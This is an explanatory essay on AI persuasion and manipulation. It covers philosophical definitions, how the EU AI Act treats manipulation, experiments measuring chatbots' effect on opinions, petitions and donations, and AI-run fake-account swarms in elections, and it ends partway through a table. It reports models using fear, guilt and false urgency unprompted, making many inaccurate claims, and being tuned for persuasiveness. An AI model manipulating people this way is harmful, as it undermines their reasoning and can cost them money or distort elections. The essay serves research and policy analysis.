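# AI persuasion and manipulation at scale: whether it is an extreme risk, and how the EU AI Act defines and bans it

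## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and extreme risk

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most of the current concern is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can hold a conversation on almost any subject and adjust their arguments to each person. A salesman or canvasser can do that too, but a company or government with a language model can do it with millions of people at once. Some of this influence is welcome, such as a chatbot persuading a smoker to quit, and some is closer to fraud or propaganda. Regulators and AI companies have therefore had to decide where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable influence, and how dangerous the unacceptable kind could become.

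The European Commission and OpenAI have disagreed about whether manipulation is a severe risk. In July 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Three months earlier OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dropped persuasion from the severe risks it tracks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over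 30 countries, covers influence and manipulation in the same chapter as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Some of this disagreement is about evidence. A good deal of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

### The vocabulary of influence

In an invented example, Ana needs €10,000 for a used car, and her bank's website has a chatbot that advises on loans. At 9% interest, she can repay about €318 a month over three years or about €208 a month over five. The five-year loan looks easier to repay but costs her roughly €1,000 more in interest, and the bank wants her to take it.

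*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats persuasion as the broad category and manipulation as the part of it that subverts a person's reasoning. It classes coercion and nudging as categories related to manipulation.

| Term | Meaning | The loan chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication, fair or unfair | Everything it writes to win Ana over to five years |
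| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject | It shows both totals and argues that a smaller instalment is safer on an irregular income |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason, often covertly | It mentions only the €208 and keeps coming back to Ana's fear of breaking down at night |
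| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief; usually one kind of manipulation | It tells her the five-year loan is cheaper overall |
| Coercion | Forcing a choice by taking away the acceptable alternatives | The bank blocks her account until she agrees |
| Nudging | Rearranging the options while leaving all of them open | The form opens with "five years" already ticked |

The borders are less firm than a table makes them look, and even definitions of deception differ. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind count it as deception only when someone causes the false belief deliberately. The European Commission's code uses a wider definition, which covers any model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Suppose the chatbot regularly quotes Ana and other customers an interest rate that the model has made up, as language models sometimes do, and nobody meant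 to mislead them. This is deception under the Commission's definition, but probably not under Google DeepMind's.

Nudges are also hard to classify. A surgeon who says an operation has a 90% survival rate will probably get more consent than one who says it has a 10% death rate, though the two figures mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision March 2026) leaves open when such framing becomes manipulation. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. But that doesn't excuse choosing the wording for its effect, just as unavoidable bumping on a crowded train doesn't excuse shoving someone on purpose.

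"Harmful manipulation" needs the most care because it has two meanings. Google DeepMind's researchers use it interchangeably with "manipulation", so it covers a chatbot that manipulates only Ana. The Commission uses it for a risk to large populations or to people who make high-stakes decisions, which excludes the case of Ana's car loan.

### What makes an influence manipulative

The table's definition of manipulation relies on the idea of bypassing or weakening reason, but philosophers have not agreed on what that means. Cohen (2025) argues in *An Elusive Concept* that the field still lacks a broad theory of manipulation. Two existing accounts have particularly influenced the debate about technology.

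Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits many of the worries people have about AI. Suppose the chatbot infers from Ana's typing late at night that she is tired and anxious, and makes its offer then. She has no way to notice this. If she did find out, she could weigh the bank's motive along with the other facts, and on this account she would no longer be manipulated.

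Open pressure is the hard case. Suppose the chatbot messages Ana every morning to remind her that she promised her daughter a safe car. She knows exactly what it is doing and why, and after two weeks she gives in. Most people would call that guilt-tripping or nagging, and would count both as manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept the awkward result that their theory does not. They would say that the bank coerced her if she could not resist, and that she knowingly acted on a bad reason if she could. That keeps the theory tidy, but it lets a company escape the charge of manipulation by applying pressure openly.

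Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that to manipulate people is to try to make their mental states fall short of those standards. A belief falls short when it is false, an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation, and attention when it settles on something that matters less. This account covers the chatbot that only ever mentions €208. Every sentence it writes is true and it need not keep anything about the offer secret, yet Ana focuses on the monthly figure and ignores the total.

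Emotional blackmail is harder to explain on Noggle's account. Say Ana has used the chatbot for months and grown fond of it, and it tells her, truthfully, that the bank will close her access if she borrows elsewhere. Her belief is accurate and her regret is appropriate, so no mental state is obviously faulty. In 2025 Noggle proposed that this sort of pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is itself a mistake. Some pressure may work that way, but it is doubtful that all manipulative pressure does. Some other philosophers treat pressure as a second kind of manipulation, alongside trickery. Others, like Cohen, give up on strict definitions and compare each case with the clear ones.

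AI makes it harder to define manipulation by intent. Suppose the bank's chatbot tries thousands of phrasings and keeps the ones that lead people to sign. If fear sells loans, the chatbot learns to frighten people, even though nobody at the bank chose that. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent, and others would say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which someone influences people without regard to whether the method shows them any real reasons. His proposal seems the most usable for a regulator, because an inspector can find out whether the bank checked for that but can't inspect a program's intentions.

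### Process harm and outcome harm

These disputes matter for law because manipulation can wrong a person in two separable ways. The first, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, is that the manipulator undermines the person's reasoning. By their definition, all manipulation does this. The second, outcome harm, occurs only if the attempt works and what the person then believes or does ends up hurting them.

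If the chatbot plays on Ana's fears and she takes the three-year loan anyway, there is process harm but no outcome harm. The same is true if a well-meaning bank uses the same tricks to steer her into the cheaper loan. Ana can also suffer a bad outcome without being manipulated, for example if an honest chatbot lays out every figure, she sensibly picks five years for the lower instalment, and she then loses her job and defaults.

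The usual reason for calling manipulation a harm even if Ana loses nothing is that it undermines her autonomy. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum grant that online manipulation can cost people money but regard the challenge to their autonomy as the deeper injury. Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and fully autonomous at once, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs evidence of it. Sarah Buss makes the related point that the manipulated person still chooses. These objections weaken the autonomy explanation more than the intuition that manipulation can be wrong even when it leaves the victim no worse off, which few philosophers, if any, are willing to reject.

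The EU's ban on manipulative AI, in Article 5 of the AI Act, applies only where significant harm results or is likely. Akbulut and colleagues describe this as a mainly outcome-based definition. Such a law doesn't cover manipulation that fails or that happens to benefit its target. It may also be hard to apply to small losses spread across many people. If the bank's chatbot steers a million customers into the longer loan, they lose about €1 billion in total, but no customer loses much more than €1,000.

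A law based only on the process of influence would not cover honest, open persuasion that leads people into something ruinous. It would also cover far too much, because manipulation and deception, as Buss observes, are common in ordinary life, including courtship, and are often benign. Legislators need a further criterion, and harm is an obvious candidate.

Process has the practical advantage that developers can test for it before release, by counting how often a model tries guilt or false urgency. But Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds or their behaviour, so these counts are a poor measure of harm.

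### What makes a risk extreme

"Extreme risk" is an AI policy term with no agreed legal definition. It means a risk of harm so large or irreversible that a developer should take special precautions before releasing a model, instead of fixing problems as they turn up. Many writers call this "catastrophic risk". Risk combines likelihood with severity, so an improbable event can qualify if it would be severe enough.

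Severity is the feature that people most often put numbers on. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its 2026 legal document sets a far lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The combined losses of the bank's million overcharged customers come close to $1 billion, but a threshold designed for explosions and outages doesn't cover them because they build up in monthly instalments over five years.

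Whether a risk is extreme also depends on how many people it affects, so a fraud that ruins one family is severe but not extreme. The European Commission's code lists reach among the features that contribute to a large-scale risk. It also lists asymmetry, meaning that a few actors can cause harm out of proportion to their number. AI manipulation fits both descriptions well, since one set of instructions can shape every conversation a chatbot has.

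Speed matters because harm can happen before anyone is able to respond, and irreversibility matters because some harm has no remedy. OpenAI tracks a risk only if its harms would be immediate or irreversible. Manipulation seems to fit the first criterion poorly, and whether it meets the second depends on what the manipulation is for. A court can cancel Ana's contract and order a refund, but there is no comparable remedy for an election decided by a covert campaign or a public that has stopped trusting any source of information. The case for calling manipulation an extreme risk has to rest on outcomes like these.

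The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which differs in meaning from "extreme risk". The Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The risk can concern fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the definition sets no minimum death toll. The Commission lists manipulation alongside nerve agents, but this doesn't imply that it expects comparable casualties. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" differently, for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and they classify deliberate manipulation as malicious use.

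### How the AI Act is laid out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component, such as the language model that produces the chatbot's sentences. A system is the working product built around the model, with an interface, instructions and perhaps access to the bank's data. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses a system professionally. In Ana's case, an AI company provides the model, a software firm might provide the chatbot, and the bank deploys it, so Ana herself is neither a provider nor a deployer. If the bank builds its own chatbot, it is both the provider and the deployer of the system.

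For systems, the duties depend mostly on the use:

- **Banned practices.** Article 5 prohibits a short list of uses outright, among them certain kinds of manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.
- **High-risk uses.** These are lawful, but carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. Software that scores Ana's creditworthiness belongs here. A chatbot that merely recommends a loan term is a less clear case.
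- **Transparency duties.** People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

These categories can overlap, and a system outside all of them faces few specific duties under the Act.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the base for many systems. As the law firm AKD explains in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the duties in Article 53 apply to every provider of such a model, and the code covers them in chapters on transparency and copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The experts who led the drafting of the code's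 safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties.

The bank and the model company can therefore face different questions about the same conversation. The bank has to consider whether its chatbot's dealings with customers like Ana amount to a banned practice, while a model company in the top group has to consider what its model could do to whole populations, whoever uses it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, including by recalling a model. Models on the market before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

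## How far AI changes beliefs and behaviour in experiments

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same design. Researchers recruit people online for a small fee and ask them how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some participants to chat with a language model instructed to argue for the statement. The rest are a control group, who might chat with a model about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference between their average ratings is a fair estimate of the persuasive conversation's effect. Some researchers contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the change remains.

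Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and afterwards the control group averages 46 and the persuasion group 56. The effect is ten percentage points ("points" for short). The persuasion could have moved everyone by ten points, or a fifth of them by fifty and the rest not at all, so the effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. A ten-point rise turns an opponent into a supporter if they start at 45, but not if they start at 20.

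Lin and colleagues published election experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around their 2025 elections. In the United States the model moved people by a couple of points, which David Rand, one of the researchers, called "not a huge effect", according to Scientific American. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Rand said that about one in 25 people in the United States and one in 10 in the other two countries reported a new voting intention. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that even strong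 partisans shifted, and that about a third of the initial change remained weeks later.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments so far come from a team centred on the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the University of Oxford. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the versions tested moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained.

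The team found that larger models persuade slightly better, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, can matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat its August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two are probably the same size.

Outsiders can also post-train a model to make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best score. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Llama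 3.1 8B took less than a tenth of the computing power at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so that presumption does not cover it.

Prompting also made a difference. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, and the most persuasive was an instruction to use facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their experiences, both did worse than the bare instruction, despite their good reputation among political scientists.

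The successful versions all made many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points while making 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. A similar problem appeared in Lin's election experiments. Vargiu and Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

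The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the British team told a large Llama model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but changed no more minds. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a developer could make a model more honest without losing its audience to one that lies.

### Does it help to know the person?

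Evidence conflicts on whether chatbots are more persuasive when they tailor their arguments to each user's character and weaknesses, a common fear about AI persuasion. Matz and colleagues (2024) had generative AI write messages to suit readers' psychological profiles, and Akbulut and colleagues report that these were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human opponents in online debates. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, GPT-4 with personalisation was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates that had a winner.

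Hackenburg's team found a much smaller effect from personalisation. The three ways they tried of giving models personal information added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than a point in any of the studies. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages on divisive American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

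Salvi's figure compares an AI that had information about the participant with a human, so it can't be used alone to measure how much the information contributed. The British comparison isolates that contribution in a far larger sample and deserves more weight. But it tested only a narrow range of information: a participant's starting opinion and the reasons given for it, plus in some versions nine details such as age and party. Matz's messages used psychological traits. A chatbot that someone has confided in every evening for a year would have far more information than either, and these results are a poor guide to what it could do with it.

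### AI against human persuaders

A shift of nine points is hard to judge without knowing what a capable person could achieve in the same chat. In early comparisons, models were more persuasive than humans in some studies and less persuasive in others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing studies and found practically no difference overall, though results varied a good deal with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation.

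Many such comparisons are weakened by giving the human persuaders little reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid them for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. A persuader in a chat window steered them towards one of two options, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the option they promoted. Half of the quiz takers who had a persuader were assigned Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a human.

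Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the paid human persuaders' advice 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, with 45.7% following Claude and 35.4% following the humans. Quiz takers on their own got 70% of the questions right. Their score rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55% when it argued for wrong ones.

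Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question, while the humans' persuasiveness held steady. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less willing to follow Claude's advice afterwards. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, which was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

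*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human experts in a series of experiments from October 2025 to May 2026. The experts were champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. Cash prizes went up to £1,000. The AI models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and the people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

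| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and they still lost to the AI.

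The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over them disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, which also cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. So the advantage probably comes from volume, and there is little sign in these data that the AI had any special insight into people.

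This makes it hard to say whether such a chatbot persuades rationally. It offers reasons and evidence, as rational persuasion requires, but the listener also has to be able to examine them. If the bank's chatbot gave Ana 37 facts about five-year loans in 15 minutes, she could check a few at most. Participants in these experiments were bad at spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive.

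Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. It is still surprising that a 1.9-point change lasted at least five months after one 14-minute chat. The lasting change also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

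### From opinions to actions

People can report a changed opinion on a sliding scale without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A persuasive chat with an AI, lasting about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

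More unexpectedly, changes in opinion and changes in behaviour were unrelated. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, those that shifted opinion most were no better at getting signatures. Giving facts about the issue, the best way to change minds in the earlier work, ranked last of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the techniques ranked first, at 23.7. The chats changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among people who already did. A propagandist may care more about getting sympathisers to act than about converting opponents.

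The results for donations were similar. In the last of the contests with human experts, canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered listeners another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either.

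These are small acts, and a 21-pence donation doesn't show that a chatbot could talk people out of their savings. But the lack of correlation between changes in opinion and behaviour limits what the older literature can tell us about behaviour. A model that barely changes people's opinions may still be good at getting them to do things, so a safety test that only measures opinion could miss this ability.

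### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

The experiments above mostly measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and paid less attention to whether the model used unfair means. Akbulut and colleagues set out to measure both in the Google DeepMind paper that the first section used for definitions. They use efficacy, which is how far a model changes beliefs and behaviour, as a proxy for outcome harm. Their proxy for process harm is propensity, or how often the model uses manipulative techniques.

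They ran nine studies on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each country had one study in each of three domains:

- **Public policy.** Participants considered a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one.
- **Health.** They chose between two supplements, one more powerful and the other with fewer drawbacks.

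The researchers split participants into three groups of similar size. Under "explicit steering", Gemini had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to invest in the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the prompt told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The third group read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to Gemini. The results therefore compare the effect of a conversation with that of one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than comparing it with a casual chat.

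Participants then had two chances to act. The first took little effort: they could sign a petition, or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The second involved money. In the American policy study, they could donate some or all of a $3 bonus to a group that campaigned for their view. In finance, they could keep an extra dollar or stake it on the portfolio they had just chosen, and in health, they could trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

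The researchers report the results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people strengthened their original preference after explicit steering and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among the card readers, 99 strengthened theirs and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76, where 1 would mean that Gemini did no better than the cards. The underlying shares are 49% and 17%, so the ratio makes the difference look a little larger than it is to readers unfamiliar with odds ratios.

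The first figure in each table cell is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. A star marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least halfway from the starting view to the extreme | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
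| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That ranking depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. After explicit steering, 59% of the health participants strengthened their view, compared with 49% in finance. But 58% of those who read the health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, also strengthened their view without any AI, so Gemini added almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that stronger cards may explain part of the difference. They also note that participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards on the subject.

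Indian participants also differed from British and American participants on nearly every measure, while the British and Americans were mostly similar. In policy and health, Indians were more willing to sign up or commit money, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool the steering conditions, so they may reflect how readily people agree to survey requests as much as their resistance to AI. They are still a good reason not to assume that results from Americans will hold for people in other countries.

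A second language model measured propensity by checking Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering", which means blaming or disparaging an outside group. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so Gemini sometimes manipulated without being instructed to.

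If those techniques worked, the explicitly steered group should have changed a good deal more. But the two groups did not differ significantly on any outcome in public policy, and in finance they differed on only one, strengthened preferences. People changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with othering or attempts to sow doubt about other sources of information. The techniques may not have caused these differences, since Gemini could have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

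Health is the exception, with explicit steering getting 55% of opponents to switch sides and non-explicit steering only 41%. It is unclear whether manipulation caused this difference, because the second model rated only the policy conversations. Its ratings are also unreliable in borderline cases. It matched experts' labels on about 95% of clear examples, but ordinary people's labels on only 57% of a harder set.

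Another reason not to treat the efficacy figures as a measure of manipulation is that they count every change of mind, including those caused by a good argument. A developer therefore has to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how effectively it changes minds, since a model that rarely plays on guilt or fear may still be very effective at moving people towards a goal they don't know about.

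Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to language models playing participants, and the rate of manipulative replies roughly doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. Tests with simulated users are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they evidently produce different conversations from tests with people, so they are not an easy substitute.

### Why real life may differ

The participants in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes reading arguments, and most were paid to do so. Outside a survey, people tend to stop reading. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of getting people to engage at all limits AI persuasion more than the choice of technique does. This difference in engagement is probably the strongest reason to think that the headline effects are larger than those AI would have in everyday life.

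Other features of the experiments may lead them to understate the effects. Participants in Lin's election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, but a voter who takes a chatbot for a neutral adviser doesn't know this. In the later contests, listeners had no prior relationship with either the human experts or the AI. A chatbot that someone already likes and trusts might be more persuasive than either.

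Ethics rules also keep researchers from testing the cases that matter most. Google DeepMind's team could not set out to harm anyone, so it invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and no participant could lose more than a few dollars. Each session ended with a video and a compulsory quiz that explained the deception. These precautions are right, but they mean the evidence falls well short of the significant harm that the EU's ban requires. The debriefing also rules out a clean test of how long the change would have lasted without correction.

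The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer the most capable, and it is hard to predict how much more persuasive their successors are. The 2025 results suggest that greater size alone would make models only modestly more persuasive, but a single update to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness by more than twice as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would have. If persuasion depends on the number of claims a model makes, it may also be limited by how many a reader can take in during a quarter of an hour.

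Nearly all of the evidence also comes from people who had one or two conversations with an AI on a given subject, while many people now talk to chatbots every day. Repeated conversations could renew an effect before it fades. They could also make people more sceptical, as seems to have happened in Liu's quiz, where participants trusted Claude less readily after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. But that quiz had only ten questions, and participants had a financial incentive to notice the mistakes.

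## What changes when AI influence is used on whole populations

Talking to a million voters for 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours, a year's work for about 125 canvassers. A language model can hold all those conversations at once for the price of the computing. But somebody still has to get a million voters to start talking, and much of the disagreement about AI's influence on whole populations is about how hard that is.

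### What scale adds

With AI, covert campaigns abroad also need far fewer translators and writers who can pass for locals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes people who gave ChatGPT instructions in Russian and got back social media posts in English and Spanish. Another group used ChatGPT to translate Russian articles into Argentinian Spanish.

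Operators can also keep testing their messages. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect automated campaigns to run millions of small experiments comparing versions of a message and to spread the most successful ones immediately. The British experiments showed that a small model becomes much more persuasive when it picks the best of a dozen draft replies. Those researchers could ask participants what they believed afterwards, but an operator on social media mostly sees likes, clicks and replies. Its tests will therefore find the messages that get attention, which may not be the ones that change minds.

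### Fake crowds

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The accounts adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text on a fixed schedule. Platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent, so a swarm that varies its slang and posting times is harder to catch.

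Suppose Ana is choosing a car loan and reads a forum where, over several weeks, forty members mention that they were glad they took five years to repay. Their posts would be fairly good evidence if they came from forty separate customers, but if the bank runs all forty accounts, she has heard from one interested party forty times. None of the posts needs a good argument to persuade her, because so many people seem to agree.

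Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus, and argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Synthetic consensus also makes groups worse at getting things right. The average of many people's guesses is often better than an expert's guess, but only if they guess independently, and a swarm can make many people copy one source without realising it.

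The same accounts could harass a journalist or politician, adapting to each reply, until the person withdraws from public life. Being exposed might even help the operator, since people who learn that a forum was full of bots may start accusing its real members. These are mostly forecasts, and Schroeder and colleagues say the outcomes depend on how platforms are run. They add that some people may respond by relying more on professional journalism, which would weaken the effect.

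### One assistant with millions of users

Unlike a swarm, a popular assistant already has a large audience. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. Human advisers have biases that differ from one person to the next and partly cancel out across a population, but an assistant with a slight bias repeats it in every conversation. That bias can come from the training data without anyone intending it.

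Users may not notice it either. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with the help of AI suggestions that favoured one side. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. This laboratory result doesn't show how a slight bias affects people over a year of ordinary use.

Outsiders are also trying to change what assistants tell people. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that a small industry now advises American candidates on how to shape chatbots' answers about them. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative campaign research group.

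Covert campaigns can benefit from the same opening. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video that falsely accused Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to testers who asked about it.

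When a rumour is new, reliable outlets have published nothing about it, so a chatbot that searches the web finds only the rumour. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes the chatbots as a new way to distribute false claims, which seem more authoritative when presented as answers. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. The false answers reached only people who asked, probably far fewer than saw the video.

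### From one conversation to an electorate

To get from a laboratory effect to an effect on a population, multiply the steps in between:

*lasting change = people reached × share who engage × effect on each × share that persists − what counter-persuasion undoes*

In a hypothetical country with ten million voters, a covert campaign shows two million of them a link to its chatbot, and one in a hundred of those two million has a full conversation with it. The example assumes that 4% of the people who have a conversation change their vote, roughly the share in the American election experiment who reported a new voting intention. A third of these changes last until polling day, and the other side then wins back half of those remaining.

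Suppose instead that two million voters use an assistant that leans slightly towards one candidate. Of these, 40% ask it about the election, which is 8% of all voters. This share is realistic: *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey which found that 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Assume that the assistant changes only 1% of the votes of those who ask, since it isn't trying to win an argument.

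| Step | Covert chatbot | Leaning assistant |
|---|---|---|
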